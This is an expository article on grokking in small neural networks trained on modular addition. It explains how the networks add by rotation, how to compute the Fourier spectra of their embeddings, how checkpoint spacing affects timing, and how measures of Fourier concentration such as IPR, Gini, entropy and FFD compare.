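# Fourier analysis of learned embeddings as a sign of generalisation during grokking

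## Grokking and the periodic solution to modular addition

Grokking is a delay in how some neural networks learn. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training gradually changes those weights until the program answers a set of example questions correctly. Usually a network that improves on the examples also improves on similar questions outside the training set. In grokking, however, the network gets every training example right early on but fails at new ones for a long time, then starts to get those right too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect and took its name from a word that Robert Heinlein coined for a novel.

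Researchers have examined the delay most closely on modular addition, in which two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 are added and the count starts again from zero on reaching p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. The values 0 to p − 1 are called residues. There are only p² possible pairs, so an experimenter can write out the whole table of answers, train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest.

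In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, for 40,000 steps, using the same 30% of the pairs (about 3,800) at every step. The network had memorised these pairs by about step 1,400. Its validation accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it answered correctly, stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 steps. The plateau is the period between memorising and generalising. Its length depends on the share of pairs used for training. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, while with 10% or 20% it had still not generalised when the run ended.

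The training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, is the curve people usually watch, but it gives little warning of the change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, followed 20 runs at p = 31 over a window of training that they had fixed beforehand. Throughout the window, the networks got every training pair right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The weights were changing in a way that can be seen only by examining them or what they compute.

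The embedding matrix is the first place to look. The network receives each residue as an abstract symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and first replaces it with a row of numbers called the residue's embedding. In the p = 113 transformer, each row holds 128 numbers. The rows start out random and training adjusts them, so any order among them comes from training. Power and colleagues had already seen hints of such order in the output layer. In two-dimensional plots of the output-layer weights from some networks trained on modular addition, the residues formed a ring in which each residue was followed by the one 8 greater, modulo p.

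### Storing answers or computing them

Two different kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. One works as a lookup table that stores the answer to each training pair in its weights, and its outputs for other pairs are arbitrary. The other computes the answer from a and b by a rule, and a correct rule works for every pair, including those not in the training set.

Training on some random labels can distinguish storing answers from learning the rule. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs but gave one training pair in ten a random label. No rule predicts these labels, so the network can reproduce them only by storing them. The results depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that a weight survives only if reducing the training error keeps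 restoring it. With no decay, the network fitted all its labels, including the random ones, but scored zero on the held-out pairs. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001, it was nearly perfect on the held-out pairs, the clean pairs and the random labels. At 0.0005 it kept the rule but lost the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed to converge. The same weights can evidently hold both the stored answers and the rule, but decay removes the stored answers more easily.

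Nanda and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. A lookup table needs more weight as it stores more pairs, while the rule needs the same amount however large the training set is. Past some size, the rule would fit the data with less weight than the table, so a penalty on weight would favour it. This would also explain why they saw immediate generalisation when the training set was large.

Weight decay also affects how soon a network generalises. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 23 over a grid of 84 by 90 settings of weight decay and learning rate (the size of each training step). The time to generalisation scaled inversely with the product of the two, so halving the weight decay at a fixed learning rate roughly doubles that time. When weight decay was too strong, the networks could not fit their training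 data.

It is less clear whether grokking needs weight decay at all. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their best-known run, on division modulo 97, to show how late generalisation can begin. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while validation accuracy took nearly a million to catch up. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, also obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. Weight decay may mainly speed up a change that some networks undergo anyway, but these experiments don't settle the question because they differ in loss function and optimiser.

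A delay in generalisation does not by itself prove that new structure is forming. Pracher and colleagues point out that even linear models, whose features never change, can show delayed generalisation with the same dependence on learning rate and decay. For modular addition, the evidence for new structure comes from the structure itself rather than from the delay.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition can be represented as rotation around a circle. If the p residues are equally spaced, with residue a at angle ωa, where ω = 2π/p, then adding b means turning by a further angle ωb. Sums wrap around at p because p steps make one full turn. More generally, ω can be 2πk/p for a whole number k, called the frequency, so that p steps make k full turns. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 different nonzero frequencies, since k and p − k give the same cosine at every residue.

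A network can carry this out with multiplication and addition alone. In the version that Nanda and colleagues describe, the embedding supplies cos ωa and sin ωa for the first residue and the same pair for the second. The middle layers combine them by the angle-addition identities:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

These two numbers fix where the sum lies on the circle. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by a third identity:

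cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) · cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) · sin ωc

For a given c, the factors cos ωc and sin ωc are constants, so a single layer of weights can compute this last step as a weighted sum. For prime p, the score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. The network adds these scores over several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

The case p = 7 is small enough to work out in full. Let a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. A candidate's score depends only on how many steps around the circle it is from 2, in either direction.

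| | Right answer (c = 2) | 1 step away (c = 1, 3) | 2 steps away (c = 0, 4) | 3 steps away (c = 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but only narrowly, at 1 against 0.62 for the runner-up. The other two frequencies also have runners-up at 0.62, but for different wrong answers. Adding all three frequencies gives 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. For any odd p, the full set of frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every other.

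With a larger p, a single frequency becomes nearly useless. At p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.998. The network's probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so a confident answer from one frequency would require multiplying the scores by several thousand, and weight decay penalises weights that large. Adding a second and third frequency widens the gap with much smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues give an example from their own network, where frequency 14 scores 0.998 at eight steps from the right answer, but frequency 35 scores −0.990 there, so their sum is close to zero. At sixteen steps, both score high, at 0.994 and 0.961, but frequency 52 scores −0.65 and lowers the total.

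A network can solve modular addition without using every frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a margin that grows with log p, although the largest possible margin requires all of them. When p is prime, any sum of these cosines with positive amplitudes ranks the right answer first, and the choice of frequencies affects only the margin. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a sum of such cosines fitted only on the training pairs classified every held-out pair correctly in every run at p = 31. This success is better evidence about the formula than about the network, because the formula has the addition rule built into it.

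Wang and colleagues argue that training finds waves because of how the data is structured. When a is fixed, the answers for b = 0, 1, 2 and so on are the list of residues shifted by a places. Waves are the patterns for which such a shift changes only the phase, the horizontal position of the crests. As a result, each frequency grows independently of the others, in an approximation that holds while the weights are small. Whichever frequency happens to start with an advantage in a given neuron (hidden unit) comes to dominate it, and weight decay removes the neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

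### Weights that carry out the rule

Gromov wrote the solution down as explicit weights, so that a network can add without any training. The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first takes one number for a and one for b, adds them and squares the total. The second layer forms, for each candidate c, a weighted sum of these squares. For a neuron of frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, the weights are:

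- first layer, for a: cos(ωa + φ₁)
- first layer, for b: cos(ωb + φ₂)
- second layer, for c: cos(ωc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. In this network the first layer acts as an embedding, since each residue selects its own set of first-layer weights.

The squaring supplies the multiplication that the identities call for. The square of a sum contains twice the product of its two parts, and the product of two cosines splits into a wave in a + b and a wave in a − b. When the second layer multiplies the a + b wave by its own cosine, one of the resulting terms is

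½ cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

The condition on φ₃ makes the phases in this term vanish, so every neuron contributes a wave that peaks at the right c. The other terms still have random phases and largely cancel when summed over many neurons. Because this cancellation is statistical, the weights become more accurate as the number of neurons grows. Gromov also found numerically, but did not prove, that the same weights work when squaring is replaced by the more common ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The network then needs more neurons to reach full accuracy.

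Training produces much the same solution. In the networks that Gromov trained, the weights became periodic and the quantity φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23, a cosine of a single frequency fitted each neuron's weights almost perfectly. The output phase was twice the input phase. This matches Gromov's condition, because the network uses the same first-layer weights for both inputs, which makes φ₁ and φ₂ equal. He, Wang and colleagues calculate that sharing these weights also adds false peaks to the scores at 2a and 2b, about half as high as the true one. They trained on the complete table for this analysis, so it addresses the form of the solution but not the delay before generalisation.

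A transformer has more parts and no squaring step, but Nanda and colleagues analysed their trained p = 113 network and found that it adds by rotation too. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were substantially present in the embedding matrix, and the later layers made significant use of five, called the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The middle layers form the products in the angle-addition identities, and a weighted sum of five cosines in a + b − c accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Four more runs from other random starting points learned the same procedure with different frequencies, three or four in each.

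A rule of this kind should be detectable in the embedding matrix, without testing the network on held-out pairs. Each column of the matrix contains p numbers, one per residue, and the discrete Fourier transform expresses the column as a sum of waves. If a network adds by rotation, a few frequencies should hold most of the amplitude. A lookup table can use any distinct rows, including random ones, whose amplitude is spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expect a memorised solution to be spread out in the same way.

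Even in theory, a concentrated Fourier spectrum is not conclusive evidence of generalisation. A network that stores the answers as a lookup table may also contain periodic components, even though the table does not require them. In Gromov's solution, each neuron uses one frequency but the network as a whole uses all of them, so the concentration is visible only in individual neurons. But if the inference from concentration to generalisation is broadly right, a spectrum that concentrates in a few frequencies during the plateau is a sign that the rule is forming while validation accuracy is still near chance.

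## Computing the Fourier spectrum of an embedding matrix

A Fourier spectrum describes a network at one moment in training, so the calculation starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. It uses only the rows of the embedding matrix that stand for residues. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied reads a, b and an "=" sign, so its matrix has 114 rows for p = 113. Balcells (2024) drops the last row, which stands for "=", in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a replication of their analysis with code. If that row were left in, the transform would have length 114, and a wave that makes a whole number of turns in 113 rows would match none of the transform's frequencies exactly, so some of the wave's power would leak into neighbouring frequencies.

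The Fourier transform runs down each column of the embedding matrix, which lists one embedding dimension's value for every residue. A periodic pattern is a pattern in how that value changes from one residue to the next, so only a column can show it. Balcells found this counterintuitive because each row represents a residue, but the order of entries within a row is arbitrary. Shuffling the 128 dimensions and making the matching change in the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged.

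Let E(n, j) be the entry for residue n in column j. For each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the transform compares the column with a cosine and a sine, summing over n from 0 to p − 1:

C(k, j) = √(2/p) · Σₙ E(n, j) · cos(2πkn/p)

S(k, j) = √(2/p) · Σₙ E(n, j) · sin(2πkn/p)

The spectrum here omits frequency 0, the constant term, because it measures the column's average, which adds the same amount to every residue's embedding and so cannot help the network tell residues apart. The constant term can still be large. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) gives spectra for the attention keys of a p = 113 transformer (the vectors that help decide how much weight each input gets). The constant term held about 68% of the power before the network generalised and 11% afterwards. If the constant term were included, that fall alone would nearly triple the average share of the other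 frequencies.

The constant term can also distort comparisons between networks. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, report that a transformer's five largest components held 98.5% of its embedding's power, compared with about 75% in two networks without attention. One of the transformer's five components was the constant term, so its percentage includes four frequencies and an average, while the percentage for the other networks includes five frequencies.

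The next step merges the cosine and sine parts of each frequency and adds up the result over all columns. Dividing by the total then gives the power shares:

P(k) = Σⱼ [C(k, j)² + S(k, j)²]

share(k) = P(k) / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P((p − 1)/2)]

Merging the cosine and sine parts matters because the split between them depends only on the wave's phase. Without merging, the same wave would count as one component or two depending on where its crests fall. He et al. also merge the two parts, but they keep the phase to check how a neuron's input and output weights line up.

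Standard software often returns complex numbers instead of sines and cosines, and then each frequency appears twice, at k and at p − k, with equal power. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* lists the six indices with the most power in the embedding as 49, 64, 97, 16, 6 and 107. As the paper notes, these are three frequencies, since 49 + 64, 97 + 16 and 6 + 107 all equal 113. After merging, their shares of the power in the generalised network are about 44%, 25% and 20%.

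Parseval's identity gives the shares a plain meaning. If m(j) is the average of column j, then

Σₙ [E(n, j) − m(j)]² = Σₖ [C(k, j)² + S(k, j)²]

The left side is the column's total variation across residues, and the right side splits it up by frequency. A share of 0.25 therefore means that one frequency accounts for a quarter of the variation in the whole embedding. The identity is also a quick test for mistakes in the code. In Python, with the NumPy library, the full procedure for odd p takes four lines:

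```
E = W_E[:p]                          # rows for residues only
F = np.fft.rfft(E, axis=0)[1:]       # down the columns, constant dropped
power = (np.abs(F) ** 2).sum(axis=1) # summed over dimensions
share = power / power.sum()
```

The function `rfft` returns each pair k and p − k only once, which takes care of the merging.

### An example with p = 7

One example is a single column whose entries are cos(2π·2n/7) for n = 0 to 6. To two decimals they are 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22. They sum to zero, so there is no constant term, and their squares sum to 3.5. We then swap the first two entries.

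| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original column | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.5 |
| First two entries swapped | 9.2% | 44.4% | 46.4% | 3.5 |

The column still contains the same seven numbers and has the same total power, but frequency 2 no longer has the largest share. The spectrum depends on which residue each value is assigned to, which is why it can distinguish a rotation from a lookup table. The swap has a large effect here because it moves two of only seven entries. At p = 113, a single swap would barely change the spectrum.

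### Which frequencies win

Some reorderings move the shares to other frequencies without changing their sizes. For example, reading the original column in steps of three puts the entry for residue 3n mod 7 at position n. The entries are then 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62, which are the values of cos(2πn/7), a pure wave of frequency 1. In general, replacing n by mn, for a fixed m that is not a multiple of the prime p, moves the power at frequency k to frequency mk mod p (or to p minus that number, if it is above p/2).

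The task does not change either, because ma + mb = m(a + b), so a network trained on the renamed residues would have the same addition table to learn. No frequency suits the problem better than another, and the ones a network learns depend on its random starting weights and on randomness in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses the same renaming to compare neurons. It multiplies the index by the number that turns a neuron's frequency into 1. After this step, neurons from three architectures, all trained at modulus 59, show qualitatively the same pattern.

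This undercuts one of Manir and Rupa's inferences. Their two networks without attention, which used different activation functions, shared frequencies 6 and 21 among their top five, and the researchers took this as a hint of a common algorithm. But two networks can run the same algorithm without sharing any frequencies. Two random sets of five from the 48 available frequencies would also share at least two about 8% of the time, and both networks used the same random seed, which may have given them similar starting weights.

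Two runs with the same seed can learn different frequencies. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, includes a p = 113 transformer that learned four frequencies. An earlier run with the same configuration, seed and data split learned those four plus one more. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the GPU, amplified over 40,000 steps.

Averaging the spectra of several runs frequency by frequency flattens peaks that occur at different frequencies in different runs. Sorting each run's shares from largest to smallest before averaging avoids this.

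The argument is limited when the modulus is composite, because frequencies that share a factor with the modulus are a separate class. At modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six residues, so it has the same value at 1 and 7. The argument also doesn't cover reorderings other than multiplication by a fixed number, which can change the shares completely, as the swap did. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that, for modular multiplication, an embedding's spectrum looks flat in the usual order but becomes sparse after the right reordering.

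### Where to apply the transform

The embedding matrix takes the least computation to analyse, but the same transform works on any part of the network with an axis indexed by residues. The table gives the sizes for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has 128 embedding dimensions and 512 hidden neurons.

| Place | Numbers to transform | Transform | Held-out inputs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 14,464 | Over input residues | No |
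| Hidden-layer weights, traced back to the input residues | 57,856 per attention head | Over input residues | No |
| Neuron-to-logit map | 57,856 | Over output residues | No |
| Hidden activations | 6.5 million | Over a and b | Yes |
| Output logits | 1.4 million | Over a and b | Yes |

The embedding spectrum shows only how the network encodes its inputs. It can therefore include a frequency that later layers don't use, such as the sixth one in Nanda and colleagues' network. It can also show no periodic structure in a small model whose outputs are periodic.

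The Fourier transform of the hidden-layer weights shows which frequencies reach each neuron. He et al. transformed each neuron's input weights directly, because most of their networks had no separate embedding. In a transformer, Balcells first multiplies the embedding by the weight matrices between it and the neurons, which gives one number for each residue, neuron and attention head. This product leaves out the attention weights, which vary with the input. Computing a separate spectrum for each neuron is usually better than pooling them, because the pooled spectrum of a solution like Gromov's is flat.

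The neuron-to-logit map is the product of the last two weight matrices. It converts neuron activity into logits, the scores for each candidate answer c, so the Fourier transform runs over c. Nanda and colleagues used this map rather than the embedding to identify the key frequencies in each run. In their main network, the cosines and sines of five frequencies reproduced the map with an error below 0.55% of its size, and the sixth frequency was absent from it. The map leaves out a connection that bypasses the hidden neurons. Removing that connection hardly affected their network, but its effect would need checking in another network.

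Some networks have no final matrix with a row for each answer. The model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) lacks one because it answers by generating an image.

To check whether the network multiplies its waves together, as the angle-addition identities require, one has to run it on all p² input pairs, because the weights alone do not show this. Balcells arranges each neuron's 12,769 activations in a 113 × 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other, and takes the Fourier transform along both. A neuron that only adds its inputs has power along the edges of the transformed grid, in terms such as cos ωa or sin ωb. Products such as cos ωa · cos ωb appear in the interior, in blocks of four for each frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation explained by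 waves and products of waves at a single frequency.

The same analysis can be applied to the logits, which in this network had only twenty sizeable components, four for each of the five key frequencies. The logit spectrum gives the closest view of what the network computes. It is less useful as an early warning because it requires running the network on the held-out pairs, and those outputs can be used to measure accuracy directly.

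Averaging the logits over all pairs that have the same error, c − (a + b), is a shortcut that leaves one list of p numbers. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* does this, but averaging can make the network look better than it is by hiding errors on individual pairs. At a checkpoint with 13% held-out accuracy, the averaged score was already highest at zero error, and its three strongest frequencies were the same as after generalisation.

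### One network read at every stage

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) applies the transform at every stage of one trained recurrent network. A recurrent network reads its input symbols one at a time and updates a hidden state, here a list of 256 numbers, after each one. Rangamani trained the network on 30% of the pairs at p = 113, and its test loss reached zero after around 4,000 steps.

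The state after the first symbol depends only on a, so a one-dimensional transform is enough, as it is for the embedding and output matrices. The states after b and after "=" depend on both numbers, so they need a two-dimensional transform. The same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated at every stage. The embedding and output matrices share no weights, so the design did not force them to agree. Their agreement makes it much more likely that the rest of the network uses the frequencies found in the embedding.

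Rangamani also found that the embedding and output matrices could each be reduced to 12 independent directions without losing accuracy. That is two directions for each frequency, the number needed for a cosine and a sine. In further runs with 30% to 70% of the pairs, the number of frequencies varied between six and eight, and the number of directions was always double that.

A frequency could peak in the spectrum without the network depending on it. When Rangamani deleted any single frequency from the output matrix, accuracy stayed at 99.4% or above. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three deleted, 28.3% with four, and chance with all six. Because these results come from a fully trained network, they don't show whether the embedding or the later stages became periodic first.

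The transform is simple enough to include in training. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani penalise the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output matrices in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, and train up to three times faster. A sparse spectrum is weaker evidence of generalisation in such a network, because the penalty encourages sparsity whether or not the network has learned the rule.

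### Checkpoint spacing and timing

The interval between checkpoints limits how precisely we can time the change in the spectrum relative to the rise in validation accuracy. If both are measured every 1,000 steps, each change happened at some point in the 1,000 steps before the checkpoint that first shows it. A recorded lead of 1,000 steps could therefore be a true lead of anywhere from just above zero to just under 2,000 steps. If both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, we can't tell which came first.

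Manir and Rupa's results show this rounding. Most of their reported times are multiples of 2,000 steps. They report one configuration, with the same seed, as generalising at step 33,000 in one experiment and 34,000 in another, a difference that a coarser logging interval would produce. The rounding hardly affects their comparisons, because the delays are tens of thousands of steps long, but it would matter a great deal for an early-warning signal. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Yongzhong Xu found that a different signal, based on the curvature of the training loss, appeared 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Logging every 2,000 steps could miss that lead entirely.

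575-lab saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and recorded accuracy at every step. In its p = 113 run, held-out accuracy passed 90% at step 10,017. The residues formed a clean circle at one of the four frequencies by step 9,600, about 400 steps earlier, and at another only by step 10,300. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the first circle would have appeared at step 10,000, just 17 steps before accuracy passed 90%, and the second at step 11,000. The right spacing also depends on the length of the plateau. Saving every 100 steps gives almost a hundred checkpoints on the plateau of that run, but only about fifteen in 575-lab's p = 53 run, which generalised by step 1,637.

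An embedding matrix of this size is small enough to save often. It takes up about 58 kilobytes at standard precision, so saving it alone every 100 steps for 40,000 steps needs about 23 megabytes. Computing the spectrum during training and storing only the 56 shares takes even less space.

The rule for dating each event also affects the lead. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured the curvature signal every 100 to 500 steps on two language-like tasks. Xu counted a network as having generalised only once accuracy stayed at 98% or more for three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates it could jump above the threshold and fall back. The signal had to exceed both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum. A looser threshold would usually have produced a longer lead, but also more false alarms in runs that never generalise. *Distributional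 Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports each lead with its false-alarm rate, and a lead measured from a Fourier spectrum should be reported the same way.

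## Reducing the spectrum to a single number

At p = 97, the spectrum of one checkpoint consists of 48 power shares, so a run with a hundred checkpoints produces nearly five thousand of them. To plot a spectrum against validation accuracy, researchers reduce it to a single number, its Fourier concentration. They use several formulas, which can rank two networks in opposite orders. Below, n is the number of frequencies, (p − 1)/2, and share(k) is the power share of frequency k, with sine and cosine merged and the constant term left out.

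### Four measures built on power shares

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. It runs from k/n for a flat spectrum to 1. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the power is divided within the top k. With k = 5, three equal waves and five equal waves both score 1, while eight equal waves score 0.625. Manir and Rupa used k = 5, and the 75% they found in networks without attention could come from about seven roughly equal waves or from five waves on top of noise. Because their transformer scored higher, they suggest that attention favours a sparser solution, but a higher score could also come from less noise rather than fewer waves.

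The value of k also has to be fixed in advance. Networks trained on modular addition have learned between three and eight frequencies. Choosing k from the final spectrum would make an early-warning signal depend on information that isn't available during the plateau.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares:

IPR = Σₖ share(k)²

The IPR runs from 1/n for a flat spectrum to 1 for a single wave. Its reciprocal can be read as an effective number of frequencies, since m equal waves give an IPR of exactly 1/m. Gromov brought the measure into grokking research from physics, where it describes how localised a wave is. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) writes it as (‖v‖₄ / ‖v‖₂)⁴, where v is the list of Fourier coefficients, ‖v‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, and ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This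 is the same quantity, because squaring a coefficient gives its power. Squaring the shares makes small ones almost vanish, so the IPR reveals little about the noise beneath the peaks.

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works equally well for power:

Gini = (1/2n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |share(i) − share(j)|

The Gini coefficient is 0 for a flat spectrum and 1 − 1/n for a single wave, where n is the number of frequencies. It is insensitive near the top of its range. At p = 97, one pure wave scores 0.98 and five equal waves score 0.90, although their inverse participation ratios (IPRs) are 1 and 0.2.

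Normalised entropy runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a single wave to 1 for a flat spectrum:

entropy = −Σₖ share(k) · ln share(k) / ln n

A share of zero contributes nothing to the entropy. Small shares affect the entropy far more than they affect the IPR, so low-level noise across many frequencies can keep the entropy high after clear peaks have formed. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a different entropy, computed from the covariance of the network's activations.

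### Two measures that treat sine and cosine separately

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, introduced two measures for comparing addition with other modular operations. Both start from the sizes of the cosine part and the sine part of each frequency, taken over all columns:

A(k) = √(Σⱼ C(k, j)²)

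B(k) = √(Σⱼ S(k, j)²)

Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the fraction of these 2n sizes that exceed a threshold η, set at half of the largest:

FFD = (1/2n) · [number of k with A(k) > η · max A + number of k with B(k) > η · max B]

A low FFD means a few frequencies dominate. The largest cosine and the largest sine always pass the threshold, so the minimum is 1/n, and the maximum is 1.

Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures whether each frequency is mostly cosine or mostly sine:

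FCR = (1/n) · Σₖ min(A(k)/B(k), B(k)/A(k))

The FCR is 1 when the cosine and sine parts are equal at every frequency and 0 when every frequency has only one of them. In Furuta and colleagues' one-layer transformers at p = 97, learning addition lowered the FFD of the embedding and left the FCR high, while learning multiplication lowered the FCR and left the FFD at 1.0. The FCR therefore does not measure concentration. It also gives every frequency equal weight, which is a drawback for addition because, in a network with five strong frequencies at p = 97, the other 43 contribute most of the average.

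The paper's code is a better guide for recomputing these measures than its printed formula. The formula sums over only the first half of the residues, while the code sums over all p. Sines and cosines are no longer independent over half the residues, so a pure cosine would also register as sines at neighbouring frequencies.

The FFD applies its threshold to amplitude, so η = 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the largest power. Frequencies just below the threshold are not counted, however many there are. Suppose five frequencies have equal power and the other 43 each have 24% as much. The five then hold only a third of the total power, but the FFD is 0.10, the same as if the other 43 were absent.

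Furuta and colleagues also report that the timing of the signal depends on the threshold η. With a lower threshold, the FFD began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100% on addition, subtraction and ab + b. With a higher threshold, it settled too early. They chose 0.5 from these comparisons, so the close match they found between the fall in FFD and the rise in accuracy is partly due to their choice of threshold. A fair test of the FFD as a predictor would need new runs with η fixed in advance.

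### The measures on the same spectrum

Two made-up spectra at p = 97 show how differently the measures behave. In the first, five frequencies have 18% of the power each, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other 43. In the second, one frequency has 39.3%, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 47. The FFD values assume that each frequency's power is split equally between sine and cosine.

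| Measure | Five peaks | One peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 share | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.104 |
| IPR | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.021 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1 |
| FFD (η = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 |

The first two spectra have the same IPR, equivalent to about six effective frequencies, even though the second is 61% noise. The five-peak spectrum is more concentrated according to the top-5 share, the Gini coefficient and the entropy. The one-peak spectrum is more concentrated according to the FFD, because only one frequency passes the threshold, so the noise isn't counted.

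The weak frequencies in the five-peak spectrum contribute 0.1% of its IPR but 28% of its entropy. The IPR is therefore better for detecting that a few frequencies dominate, and the entropy is better for measuring how much noise training still has to remove. The FFD depends heavily on η here. Each weak frequency has 11% of the amplitude of a strong one, so lowering η from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the FFD from 0.10 to 1.

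None of these numbers determines the FCR, because the same power shares can give any FCR from 0 to 1, depending on how each frequency's power is split between sine and cosine.

Reporting the IPR together with the entropy or the top-5 share takes no extra work and would distinguish the five-peak spectrum from the one-peak spectrum. Storing all the shares is better, because readers can later recompute any of the first four measures from them.

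### What counts as one component

A pure cosine wave has an IPR of 1 if the calculation combines the sine and cosine at each frequency, and 0.5 if it keeps the complex entries at k and p − k separate. If it instead counts sines and cosines as separate components, a wave with phase φ has shares cos²φ and sin²φ, so its IPR is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ. This is 1 when the crest falls exactly on residue 0 and 0.5 when the phase is 45 degrees.

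He et al. used the third convention. They transformed each neuron's weights into separate sine and cosine coefficients and averaged the IPR over all neurons. With separate coefficients, a perfect wave with phase φ has an IPR of cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which averages 0.75 over all phases. They also found that the phases were spread almost uniformly around the circle, so a network in which every neuron carried a perfect wave would score about 0.75. A reader who expected 1 would wrongly conclude that the weights were still noisy.

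The convention changes other measures too. Counting k and p − k separately halves the top-5 share of the five-peak spectrum to 0.45, because the five peaks become ten. It also halves the IPR to 0.081 and raises the normalised entropy from 0.56 to 0.62. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.80, because splitting every entry in half doesn't change how unequal the entries are.

Two papers can also use the name IPR for different formulas. *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) squares the Fourier coefficients to get power and then applies the fourth-power formula, which amounts to taking eighth powers of the amplitudes. For the five-peak spectrum, this gives 0.199 instead of 0.162. The reciprocal of this value is 5.0 effective frequencies, so the weak frequencies contribute almost nothing to it.

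Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied the Fourier transform along the embedding dimensions as well as the residues, although the order of the dimensions is arbitrary. A single wave across the residues usually has a different strength in each dimension, so the second transform spreads it over many entries in a pattern that depends on that order. Their matrix also included rows for the operator and the equals sign, which blur the frequencies slightly. Both their IPR and their Gini coefficient rose sharply as a 48-layer transformer moved from memorising to generalising. That rise is informative, but the values can't be compared with an IPR computed over residues alone.

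One way to make scores comparable is to report the score an exact solution gets from the same code. Gromov did this by plotting the average IPR of his hand-written weights as a dashed line on the graph for a trained network. The network's curve levelled off below the line, which he took as a sign that some noise remained in the final weights. He found that more training and more data narrowed the gap.

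### One spectrum for the layer or one for each neuron

Pooling the spectrum across neurons can greatly change the result. In He and colleagues' p = 23 network, each neuron carries a single frequency. In an idealised version where the neurons cover all 11 frequencies evenly, each neuron has an IPR of 1 when sine and cosine are merged. But in the pooled spectrum each frequency has a share of 1/11, so the IPR is 0.091, the lowest possible value, and the normalised entropy is 1. A pooled measure can't distinguish this network from one with random weights.

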